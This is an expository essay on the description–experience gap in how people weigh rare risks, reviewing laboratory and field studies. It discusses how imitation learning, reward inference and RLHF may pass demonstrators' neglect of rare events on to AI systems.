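# Neglect of rare events by experienced demonstrators, and what AI systems trained on them inherit

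## Rare events, experience and learning from people

A doctor and a parent can disagree about a vaccine even when both know the odds of harm. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), according to *Possible Side-effects from Vaccines*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The parent has read that figure. The doctor can look it up too, but has also given the injection to many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) opened *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* with this example to ask whether a rare event's influence on a decision depends on how the person learned its likelihood.

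In one experiment, the choices of people who read the odds differed by 36 percentage points on average from those of people who sampled the outcomes for themselves. People who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probability warrants, while those who sampled tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews the evidence for it across several kinds of experiment.

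The gap matters for AI because AI systems learn much of their behavior from people, who know the risks in different ways. A driver whose steering becomes training data knows the dangers of the road from years of driving, while someone who judges whether a written plan is acceptable may know the same dangers only from text.

People learn about rare events slowly from experience. If seizures follow 1 in 14,000 injections, a doctor would have to give about 9,700 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) makes the same calculation for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. At 2 seizures in 10,000, the low end of the reported range, an even chance takes 3,466 injections and a 99% chance takes 23,024. A doctor who has never seen a seizure after an injection has correctly learned that they are uncommon,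 but can hardly tell from memory whether the rate is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

The vaccine case is an illustration; Hertwig and colleagues tested students choosing between small gambles, not doctors. Neglecting the rare event also does little damage in this case, because the diseases are much riskier than the vaccine. The parent who dwells on the seizure is more likely to make a bad decision. Descriptions of the risk also vary. CDC's *DTaP (Diphtheria, Tetanus, Pertussis) Vaccine VIS* (2021), the agency's current handout for parents, gives no odds and says only that serious reactions happen "much less often" than mild ones.

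### Expected value and decision weights

The usual yardstick for a risky choice is expected value. Multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

In one problem in the 2004 experiment, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The expected values are −3 and −3.2, so the certain loss is slightly better.

People often depart from this standard. The best-known account of how they do so is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, the influence that the outcome's probability has on the choice. Researchers infer this weight from the person's choices, and it is distinct from what the person believes the probability to be. Suppose money counts at face value. Someone who takes the gamble above is acting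 as if the loss of 32 had a weight below 3/32, or about 0.094, which underweights its true probability of 0.10. Someone who would accept a certain loss of 5 to escape the same gamble is acting as if the weight were at least 5/32, or about 0.156, which overweights it. A single choice gives only a bound, so estimating a weight takes many choices.

Because weights come from choices, a person can quote the correct odds and still underweight the event. The comparison is also always with the true probability. As Hertwig and Wulff stress, it is not with the frequency the person happened to see. A doctor who has met no seizures and gives them no weight is therefore underweighting them, even though the doctor has read the clinic's own record accurately. (Small samples like this are one cause of the gap, though a single bad experience can push people the other way.)

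Hertwig and colleagues defined a rare event as one with a probability of 20% or less, and admitted that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. The rarest event in their six problems had a probability of 2.5%. The catastrophes that worry safety engineers are far rarer, so applying the laboratory findings to them means extrapolating beyond the range of probabilities tested.

For described risks, there is a formula. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students compare gambles with a ladder of certain amounts, over three sessions each, until it was clear which certain amount each student treated as equal to the gamble. A 1% chance of losing $400 has an expected value of −$4. The median student treated it as equal to a certain loss of $14. To summarize such answers, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this weighting function:

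w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is the decision weight, and g sets how far the two differ. At g = 1 they are equal. When g is below 1, in the range estimated from people's answers, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median g was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

A loss with a probability of 0.002, or 1 in 500, gets a weight of about 0.0135, nearly seven times its true probability. Raising 0.002 to the power 0.69 gives 0.01373, and raising 0.998 to the same power gives 0.99862. Their sum is 1.01235, which becomes 1.0180 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.01373 by 1.0180 gives the weight.

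That figure is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman found that the function fits reasonably well between 0.05 and 0.95, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. So 0.0135 is a fair guess at the weight a typical person who reads the odds would give a 1-in-500 loss, though some will ignore the risk. Behavior outside the laboratory supports the general tendency to overweight small probabilities. Hertwig and Erev point to people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which seems puzzling but would make sense if they overweight small chances of both winning and damage.

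The formula describes people who have read the odds. It had few alternatives for a long time because researchers seldom studied anyone else. Hertwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of choices between a gamble and a sure thing in which participants received a description in all 226 choice situations.

### The shortcut task

A simple made-up decision makes the stakes easier to follow. A worker can take a shortcut, such as skipping a check, or do the job the safe way. The shortcut always gains 1. It also has a 1-in-500 chance of losing 1,000. The safe action gives 0. The expected value of the shortcut is

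1 − (0.002 × 1,000) = 1 − 2 = −1

so the safe action is better. Over 500 shortcuts a worker ends up, on average, 500 worse off than a colleague who never took one. Yet 499 shortcuts in 500 turn out well, and each of those leaves the worker 1 ahead of the careful colleague. After 100 shortcuts, the chance of having met no loss at all is still 82%.

What a person does here depends on the weight that the loss receives. With the amounts at face value, the possibilities look like this:

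| Weight on the loss of 1,000 | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0135 (weighting function for described losses) | −12.5 | safe action |
| 0.002 (true probability) | −1 | safe action |
| 0.001 | 0 | either |
| 0.0005 | +0.5 | shortcut |
| 0 | +1 | shortcut |

The shortcut looks attractive only if the worker gives the loss a weight below 0.001, half its true probability. Mild underweighting is therefore harmless in this task, so a worker who treats the loss as a 1-in-700 event still does the check. Someone who has read the odds and overweights them makes the right choice by a wide margin. Full prospect theory also adjusts the amounts, shrinking large ones somewhat and counting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but here those adjustments nearly cancel and the shortcut's value is still about −12.

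The task leaves out a good deal, including how the danger of a real shortcut changes from day to day. Experienced people often know which days are dangerous. A worker who skips the check only when it is safe may be showing skill, but a record of the skipped checks would look much the same as that of a worker who neglects the risk.

### Three ways to learn from people

The most direct way to train a machine on human behavior is to have it copy. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded actions serve as training data, and an imitation learner is a system that learns to act as demonstrators acted. Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning: the system receives situations paired with the action the demonstrator took in each, and learns to predict the action from the situation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the quantity that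 training minimizes, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = −E[log π(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the system assigns to the recorded action a in situation s, and E is the average over the recordings. The loss is low when the system gives high probability to whatever the person did. What happened next does not enter into it. Gao and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the outcomes of actions, scored as rewards. The justification for copying, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts it, is an assumption that the expert acts optimally. Language models go through the same procedure under another name. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has already learned from a large body of text learns to reproduce example answers to prompts, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine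 Tuning* (2026) gives a loss of the same form.

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, uses the same recordings to infer what the demonstrator wants, expressed as a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. The system then looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. If this works, the system can outperform the demonstrator, since it is free to reach the same goal by a better route. Inferring wants from actions is difficult, however. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explains that methods of this kind typically assume the person behaves optimally, apart from some random noise, given how the task really works. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and the way that person turns wants into actions.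 A method therefore has to assume the second or learn it from other data. In the shortcut task, a worker who skips the check may not much mind losing 1,000, or may mind very much but give the loss too little weight, and the recording is the same in both cases.

With ratings and comparisons, people stop demonstrating and start judging. A rater sees two answers or two pieces of behavior and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such picks, so that it predicts which option raters will prefer, and then train the AI system to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set out the standard link between picks and scores:

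P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model assigns, and the logistic function turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β, known as the rationality parameter, sets how reliably raters pick the option with the higher score. If β is 1 and raters prefer A three times in four, the model places A about 1.1 points above B. Developers usually keep β fixed, which treats every departure from the raters' real preferences as random noise. Random noise averages out over enough raters, but a bias that most of them share ends up in the scores. Horter and colleagues tested a correction for this on labels they had deliberately biased, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times in four. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how a shared bias affects training, but it did not test whether real raters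 underweight rare events.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, distinguishes learned judges from rewards that a program checks, for instance by running a test on code the model wrote. A checked reward does not depend on a rater's feelings about risk, but somebody still has to choose the tests, and the reward does not penalize the model for a rare failure that no test covers.

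Behavior cloning probably passes on the demonstrator's weighting of rare events, and the demonstrator has usually learned the risk from experience, as the doctor did. The weighting that reward inference passes on depends on how the method assumes people choose. Raters are harder to classify, because one who reads a statement of the odds is in the parent's position, while one who watches the shortcut succeed repeatedly is closer to the doctor's. Developers also combine methods, often fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations before using human feedback, so a single system can learn from both kinds of people.

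## How experience changes the weight people give rare events

To compare experiencing a risk with reading about it, most psychologists give one group of participants two buttons on a computer screen in the laboratory. Each button stands for a gamble, and each press draws one outcome from it at random. These participants usually start out knowing neither the possible outcomes nor the odds. A second group reads a full description of the same gambles, and the researchers compare the two groups' choices.

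### Three experimental set-ups

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) describes three main versions of this arrangement. In the sampling version, participants press the buttons as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice for real money.

In the partial-feedback version, every press counts from the start, and participants see only what the chosen button paid. They have to learn while they earn, and anyone who stops pressing a button stops learning about it. In the full-feedback version, every press still counts, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid.

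The shortcut task is closest to partial feedback. A worker who does the job the safe way gets 0 and does not find out whether the shortcut would have gone wrong that day. Someone working beside a colleague who takes the shortcut has something like full feedback, and a trainee in a simulator has something like free sampling. Most experiments use free sampling, which makes them easy to compare. But free sampling is also the least like a job, since mistakes have no consequences while the person is learning.

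### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues used free sampling with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Half read descriptions of the gambles and half sampled them. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every problem had 25 readers and 25 samplers. Each point was worth 2 cents. The samplers made a median of 15 presses before deciding.

The table gives the share of each group that chose the option containing the rare event.

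| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Readers | Samplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 for certain | winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for certain | losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for certain | losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
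| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for certain | winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The 36-point average comes from these six differences, all of which are statistically significant except the one in the second row. Sampling made people more willing to gamble when the rare outcome was bad and less willing when it was good, as we would expect if they gave the rare outcome less weight in both cases.

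The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the one most like a safety decision. The weighting function for described losses gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.17, so the gamble should feel like a loss of about 5.4, which is worse than the certain loss. As this predicts, most readers avoided the gamble, with 9 of 25 taking it, but 18 of the 25 samplers took it.

Taking the gamble requires only slight underweighting of the rare event, because the two options are worth nearly the same. A sampler who took it gave up 0.2 points on average, less than half a cent. The result is good evidence of the direction in which experience moves people, but weaker evidence of how far it moves them. In the shortcut task, a worker has to discount the loss by more than half before the shortcut looks attractive, so some of the 18 samplers might still have done the check.

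Experiencing the outcomes seems to contribute more to the neglect of rare events than choosing repeatedly does. The samplers made only one choice per problem that counted. Greg Barron and Ido Erev had given the same six problems to people who chose repeatedly with partial feedback, and the choice percentages in the two experiments correlated at 0.93.

*The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice: The Role of Sample Size and Experienced Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) repeated the six problems and found the gap again. It compared 44 psychology students in Basel, who sampled the outcomes, with 110 students who read the descriptions online. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 27 percentage points, and the difference was significant in five of the six problems. In the loss problem, 89% of the samplers took the gamble.

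But 63% of the readers in Basel also passed up the certain loss, which a clear majority of readers in Haifa had preferred. The difference between readers and samplers held up better with the Basel students than the claim that readers overweight rare events did. This is a reason not to assume that everyone who reads the odds in the shortcut task will do the check.

### Experience after reading the odds

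One explanation of the gap is that a sampler who has never drawn the loss of 32 may not know it exists. Professionals usually know of a danger before they meet it, so the more relevant case is someone who knows the odds and then gains experience.

In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev compares two results. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, participants made one hypothetical choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% chose the gamble, although the expected values are equal. In an experiment that Erev and co-authors published in 2017, participants chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They saw a description of the options from the start, and from the sixth round on they also saw the outcomes of both options.

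Before any feedback, participants chose the certain loss 51% of the time. After five rounds with feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time. This is a reversal, as Erev says, but it started from a nearly even split rather than a strong preference for safety. The change took strikingly little experience. If each round is an independent draw, about 77% of people would see no loss of 20 in their first five rounds of feedback. Those rounds added almost nothing to what people knew from the description, but they still changed people's choices.

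*The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* (Yechiam, Barron and Erev, 2005) reports the laboratory result closest to the shortcut task. The safer option lost 2 agorot (Israeli cents) in nearly every round and 8 once in 200 rounds. The riskier option lost 1 in nearly every round but 200 once in 200 rounds. As with the shortcut, the riskier option was better by 1 agora almost every time and occasionally disastrous.

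One group of 24 students read the odds and chose how many of 100 rounds to play on each option. They put 42% of the rounds on the risky option. Another 24 students saw the same odds but played the 100 rounds themselves, seeing the result of each, and they chose the risky option in 69% of rounds. A third group of 30 read the odds and picked one option for all 100 rounds, and 40% of them picked the risky one. The students who played the rounds themselves began much like the other two groups, choosing the risky option less than half the time in the first round, but chose it more often as they went on.

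Only four of those 24 students drew the loss of 200, and all four still chose the risky option more often than the safe one afterward.

Four people are too few to support a conclusion, and the main comparison is not strong either. The difference between 42% and 69% was significant on a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test. The risky option lost 1.995 per round on average and the safer one 2.03, so the students who took the risk did slightly better in expectation. The experiment shows that experiencing uneventful rounds reduces the influence of a known danger, but it does not show people making a mistake that leaves them worse off, as the worker in the shortcut task does.

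Experienced people may remember a danger and still give it too little weight when they act. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, ran three laboratory experiments and a field study, and concluded that people can overestimate a rare event when asked how likely it is while underweighting it in their choices. For example, a worker may give a supervisor too high a figure for the chance of an accident and still skip the safety check.

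Hertwig and Wulff conclude from several studies that when people have both description and experience, experience often takes precedence, and people sometimes ignore the description altogether. A warning has more influence when it comes before the first decision than when it follows a run of safe outcomes. This may be partly because an early warning leads people to act safely the first time, and that first action then becomes their default.

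### How large the gap is

Single experiments with 25 people per cell can exaggerate an effect. Wulff and colleagues collected 80 raw data sets that used free sampling, some of them unpublished. In these data sets, 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience and 2,208 made 31,353 decisions from description.

They measured the gap between people who sampled outcomes and people who read descriptions of them in two ways. The simpler measure compares the share of each group that takes the gamble with the rare event. If the event is a loss, the gap is how much larger that share is among samplers. If it is a win, the gap is how much smaller the share is. The other measure counts how many choices agree with prospect theory, using the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from described gambles. Those weights exaggerate small probabilities, so if samplers agree with the theory less often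 than readers do, rare events influenced their choices less.

On the simple measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points and went in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets. On the other measure, it averaged 13.4 points and went in the expected direction in 29 of 35. There was a slight sign of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the results. So the effect is real, but much smaller than the 36 points in the original experiment.

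Most of that difference comes down to the kind of choice. When people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap is about 20 points. When both options are gambles, Wulff and colleagues found almost no gap on the simple measure and a much reduced one on the other. Four of the six problems in 2004 included a sure thing, compared with only 28% of the choices in the meta-analysis. Hertwig and Wulff give the following averages, in percentage points, and add a set-up in which every choice counts:

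| | Gamble against a sure thing | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | 18.7 | 7 |
| Partial feedback | 22.7 | 7.9 |

The rows show that people who learn while their choices have consequences neglect rare events about as much as people who sample without consequences. This is reassuring for applying the findings to work.

The shortcut task is a choice between a gamble and a sure 0, so it belongs in the column with the large gaps, but many real decisions have no sure option. A driver who waits behind a tractor instead of overtaking avoids one rare accident but could still have another, such as being hit from behind. Where every option carries some small risk, experience may do less to change people's choices.

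Wulff and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. When both options are gambles, each often has its own unlikely outcome, but the simple measure is based only on the rarer one. In the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, someone who discounts both wins has little reason to switch options. The gap can still be large when one event is much rarer than the other. In 2004, it was 52 points for the choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3.

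The gap is larger for rarer events, but only in choices that include a sure thing. Hertwig and Wulff put the average gap at 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5% or less, across all kinds of choice. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference. Losses produced larger gaps than wins on the measure based on prospect theory, but not on the simple measure.

The gap also shrank with practice in the few studies that recorded the order of the problems. Practice here means that a participant had already worked through several other gambles in the same session. The finding is therefore evidence about getting used to the task of sampling and choosing, not about facing the same risk for ten years.

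Two recent experiments did not find the usual gap. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) studied what happens when people have read about one option and sampled the other, as when a patient compares a familiar medicine with a new one described in a leaflet. They had 219 students in Germany and then 248 people online choose between pairs of gambles. One group read about both options, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other.

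In the mixed group, which option people had read about made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, their choices were consistent with overweighting the rarest event 51% of the time when they had read about it and 53% of the time when they had sampled it. In the second experiment, both figures were 53%. People seemed to convert the two options to a common form before comparing them.

More surprisingly, among the groups that read about both options or sampled both, samplers in the first experiment chose in line with overweighting 55% of the time and readers 49%, the reverse of the usual result. In the second experiment, the figures were 56% and 53%, which was not a significant difference. Tiede and colleagues attribute these results to two features of their design. Most of their problems offered two gambles, with no sure thing, and their participants sampled more than usual, with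 a median of 13 draws per option in the first experiment against about 10 in earlier work. Both explanations fit the meta-analysis, but they don't fully account for the reversal, because in the first experiment it also appeared in five of the six problems from 2004, most of which include a sure thing.

Their simulation suggests that the mixed group would have shown a gap if participants had sampled less. The predicted difference was 1.5 points with 20 draws per option and 4.9 points with 5. A worker comparing a routine learned on the job with a new procedure from a manual may therefore treat the two more evenly than the basic experiments would predict, if the worker has seen enough of the routine.

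### Professionals and other experienced people

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer who had met the gamble minutes earlier. Pilots, doctors and drivers have years of practice, real stakes and formal training. The ideal test would give some of them a described version of a risk from their own job and others an experienced version, and compare the choices. None of the studies below does that, so each supports the laboratory finding only indirectly. (People who approve an AI agent's actions many times a day raise the same question.)

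The most detailed evidence comes from helicopter pilots. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish army pilots, who averaged 2,412 flight hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as a loss of power or a bird strike, from 0 to 100.

The experienced pilots knew the risks better. On average, their ratings correlated at 0.29 with the recorded frequencies of the incidents, while the trainees' ratings showed almost no correlation (−0.04). The pilots gave significantly lower ratings than the trainees did to five kinds of incident. Three of those low ratings were accurate, because bird strikes, lightning strikes and electrical failures never occurred in the incident record.

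Thomson and colleagues suggest that the trainees gave unlikely accidents a lot of weight because their instructors covered the causes of accidents in roughly equal measure, however rare they were. That fits the usual finding that people overweight rare events when they learn about them from descriptions. But the pilots had learned from other people's accidents as well as their own flights. After every accident, an investigating committee sent a report to all units, and the pilots discussed it. Their better judgment of the risks may owe as much to these reports as to their own uneventful flying.

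The same participants then answered five questions about what they would do in the air. In one, the main generator has failed on the way back to base, and someone asks the pilot to make a long detour to pick up casualties. In another, the weather is below the permitted limits and the pilot would miss a flight home by waiting. Across both groups, people with more flight hours chose the risky action more often (r = 0.42).

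So the people who judged the risks best were also the most willing to take them. Experience could have lowered the weight they gave an accident without distorting their beliefs about it, but other explanations are possible. The answers are hypothetical, and the experienced pilots were also older, at 27 to 41 compared with 22 to 24 for the trainees. Thomson and colleagues point to overconfidence. Some of the risky answers may also reflect skill, since a pilot with 2,412 hours may be safer with a failed generator than a trainee. Skill is a weaker explanation for being willing to fly in weather below the limits to catch a plane, but the single risk score combines that answer with the others.

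Training in probability might make people less prone to neglect rare events. *Experienced vs. Described Uncertainty with Expert vs. Inexpert Decision-makers*, a conference abstract by Attanasi, Cervera and colleagues, compared 60 undergraduates with 67 experts, who were statisticians at Eurostat (the European Union's statistical office) and university mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. In the preliminary analysis, the experts showed a smaller gap between described and experienced gambles, and were less inclined to neglect rare events after experiencing the gambles. They were good at probability but had no special history with the gambles, so the result gives some hope for demonstrators who know statistics but is little evidence about those whose expertise consists of having done the job for a long time.

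#### Doctors

The vaccine example makes doctors an obvious group to test, but the available studies are about related questions. In *Neural Correlates of Effective Learning in Experienced Medical Decision-Makers*, doctors had to learn from simulated patients which of two treatments worked better. Given a patient's diabetes status, one treatment succeeded 75% of the time and the other 25%. After 64 training cases, nearly half of the doctors were still choosing no better than chance.

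The doctors who learned poorly learned mostly from successes. Someone who learns this way would give little weight to a rare failure even after seeing one. However, nothing in the task was rare, so the experiment shows how badly people can learn from cases but doesn't test how they weigh a 1-in-1,000 complication.

*Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses* (2026) concerns the influence of a written account rather than direct experience. Doctors said how they would respond to simulated emergencies, some after reading a report of a real case. Among doctors with up to five years of practice, reading the report was associated with different answers in every clinical area the survey covered. Among those with 6 to 15 years, 3 of 25 comparisons were significant, and among those with more than 15 years, none were.

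Long experience may make people less responsive to a description, as Erev's experiments would suggest, or senior doctors may have already known the information in the report. The breakdown by experience was exploratory, and nonsignificant results in one subgroup are weak evidence that the effect is absent there.

#### Drivers and safety equipment

The best evidence on drivers concerns their behavior after an accident. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers that recorded rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns. After a severe collision, drivers made fewer of these maneuvers for at least two months. The number rose again in the third month, though not to its earlier level. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the crash loses its influence as safe trips accumulate. However, drivers with and without a collision made fewer risky maneuvers over time, so the overall effect of experience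 for beginners was more careful driving. Young drivers are still learning, so any growing neglect of rare crashes has to be weighed against their growing skill.

The pattern is easier to see with a precaution that takes no skill. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel chose a more expensive radio with a detachable front panel, which makes the radio less worth stealing. Yechiam reported in 2006 that most of them stopped detaching the panel after only two weeks. They had chosen to pay for protection before they had any experience of using it, and they stopped using it after a run of days without a break-in. They may have stopped partly because they gave less weight to the risk of theft, and partly because they had learned how tiresome it is to carry a panel around, which is a good reason to stop.

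People who buy insurance seem to overweight small risks, but Hau and colleagues note that people tend not to insure against rare and severe events unless the law requires it, and that only about half of the $165 billion in damage from North Atlantic hurricanes in 2005 was insured. They suggest that figures in a brochure cannot replace experience of a disaster. The price of insurance must also matter.

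#### Residents and tourists under attack

The largest natural comparison comes from Israel after September 2000, when a wave of attacks on hotels, cafés and restaurants began. Foreign tourists knew about the attacks mainly from the news, while residents also went out regularly and nearly always came home unharmed. Yechiam and colleagues used hotel statistics to compare the two groups. In the first month, nights booked by foreigners fell by almost 60% and those booked by Israelis by about 10%. A year into the attacks, foreign bookings were down 80% and domestic bookings were up 20%. Café revenues rose in 2002 and 2003. Fatal attacks continued every month, so residents were not responding to a lull.

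A telephone survey of 152 Haifa residents gave similar evidence. Of the respondents, 40% said they had planned to go to restaurants less because of the attacks. Of those, 42% had changed their minds, typically after about a month. One person had changed in the opposite direction. Because the survey asked about individuals, it suggests that the same people grew less cautious, not merely that cautious people stayed at home while others went out. However, it relied on people's memories of what they had intended.

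Yechiam and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the difference between residents and tourists. A foreigner can avoid Israeli cafés by taking a holiday elsewhere, while a resident has to give up cafés or leave the country. Some residents also went out to support businesses that had been attacked, and hotels cut their prices. These factors could together account for much of the difference without any change in the weight people give rare events. They explain less well why residents who had at first decided to stay away changed their minds within weeks. Because of these rival explanations, the researchers ran the 0.5% experiment, in which everyone faced the same costs and had the same information.

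*Emotions, Risk Perceptions and Precautionary Behavior* avoids part of the problem by comparing students on the same college campus, which was within range of rocket fire. Here too, students who lived outside the range and had little or no earlier experience of attacks were more likely to take precautions on campus than students who also faced rockets at home. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and fear was the main influence on how students judged the risk.

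### How far the laboratory is from a catastrophe

The rare events used in 2004 had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, so a person who samples even a little will often meet one. The next table shows how quickly the number of exposures needed for an even chance of meeting an event at least once grows as the event becomes rarer.

| Event | Probability | Exposures for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 32 in the 2004 loss problem | 10% | 7 |
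| Rarest event in the 2004 experiment | 2.5% | 28 |
| Large loss in the experiment by Yechiam and colleagues | 0.5% | 139 |
| Loss in the shortcut task | 0.2% | 347 |
| Seizure after the vaccine in the doctor's example | about 0.007% | about 9,700 |

The rarest event in the 2004 study was more than 12 times as likely as the loss in the shortcut task and about 350 times as likely as the seizure. Even the 0.5% loss that Yechiam and colleagues used was 70 times as likely as the seizure. If an experiment used an event as rare as the seizure, participants would each have to make thousands of choices before many of them saw it.

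Within the tested range, people tended to neglect events more as the events got rarer. This trend will probably continue for even rarer events, because almost everyone will have ignored them without suffering for it. The gap between experienced people and those who read the odds also depends on how the readers respond, and there the evidence is mixed. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants paid to avoid a 1-in-1,000 loss, but Tversky and Kahneman also warned that some readers may ignore odds that small. If both groups ignore a 1-in-a-million accident, the gap between their choices will vanish even though the risk is no smaller.

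Evidence about true catastrophes comes from history, not experiments. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements that had lived through major floods. People moved to safer ground after a flood, but the second generation moved back toward the river. The return may reflect growing neglect of the risk as the last disaster receded, but the people who returned had not experienced the flood themselves, and land near a river has advantages that the laboratory gambles leave out.

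## Why experience leads to neglect, and when it does the opposite

One worker keeps taking a shortcut because it has never gone wrong. Another has seen it go wrong, or has read the odds, and still acts as if nothing will happen today. Both neglect the rare event, but only the first would learn something new from a list of past accidents. Psychologists have argued since 2006 about how much of the description–experience gap comes from missing information and how much comes from neglecting information people already have.

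### Most small samples contain too few rare events

Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 outcomes from a gamble in which the rare event has a probability of 10%. On average they will see it twice, which matches its probability. But Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more than twice, so more people will see too few rare events than too many.

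This happens because the distribution is lopsided. Nobody can see the event fewer than zero times, but a few people will see it five or six times, and they pull the average up. Wulff and colleagues give the standard formula for the lopsidedness, or skewness, of the number of rare events in N draws:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p))

Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, 0.6 for the example above, and 2.2 for 100 rounds of the shortcut task. After those 100 rounds, 82% of workers have seen no loss, and the other 18% have seen losses at least five times as often as the true rate of one in 500.

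In the 2004 experiment, participants made a median of 15 presses, or about seven per option. Averaged over the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of those who had seen it too rarely chose the option containing it, compared with 58% of the others. When it was bad, 92% of those who had seen it too rarely chose that option, compared with 50% of the others.

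The samplers may also have been a little unlucky. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, the median student drew from that option seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the win. If everyone had drawn seven times, we would expect about 12 to miss it. This could partly explain why the original gap was so much larger than later ones.

People in the later experiments also had too little information. When they could stop sampling whenever they liked, they drew a median of 20 times across both options, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

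Two things may explain why people stop so early when drawing is free. Hertwig and colleagues point out that seven draws is about as much as short-term memory holds. Small samples also make the decision feel easier, because they tend to exaggerate the difference between the options. Wulff and colleagues found that the average outcomes of the two options differed by about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% for described gambles. The shortcut task is an extreme case, because a worker who has seen no losses has seen the shortcut do better by 1 every time and has no sign that the choice needs more thought.

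### Recent outcomes

If workers give recent outcomes more weight than old ones, their effective sample is even smaller. If a worker has taken 100 shortcuts but is swayed only by the last ten, there is a 98% chance that none of those ten led to a loss.

The evidence for this recency effect is mixed. Of 21 earlier studies that used free sampling or something close to it, ten found a recency effect, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early outcomes mattered more. Wulff and colleagues used the raw data to test whether the first or second half of each person's draws better predicted the final choice. The second half was the better predictor when participants decided when to stop, but neither half predicted better when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

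Fading memory would not produce that pattern, since the fixed sequences were generally longer and gave people more to forget. Perhaps people who can stop when they like do so just after a run of outcomes that convinces them, so their last draws agree with their choice. Wulff and colleagues consider this explanation but do not regard the question as settled. If it is right, we can learn little about work from the recency effect in these experiments, because people at work can rarely finish learning before they start choosing.

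In 2015, Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev described a "wavy" pattern in how people respond to a rare event when they make repeated choices with feedback. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues found it again in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019). In their basic task, participants chose 120 times between a certain loss of 3 and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20, and saw the results of both options each time. For about five rounds after a loss of 20, they were more willing to gamble and thought another such loss less likely. Over the next five rounds, they became more cautious.

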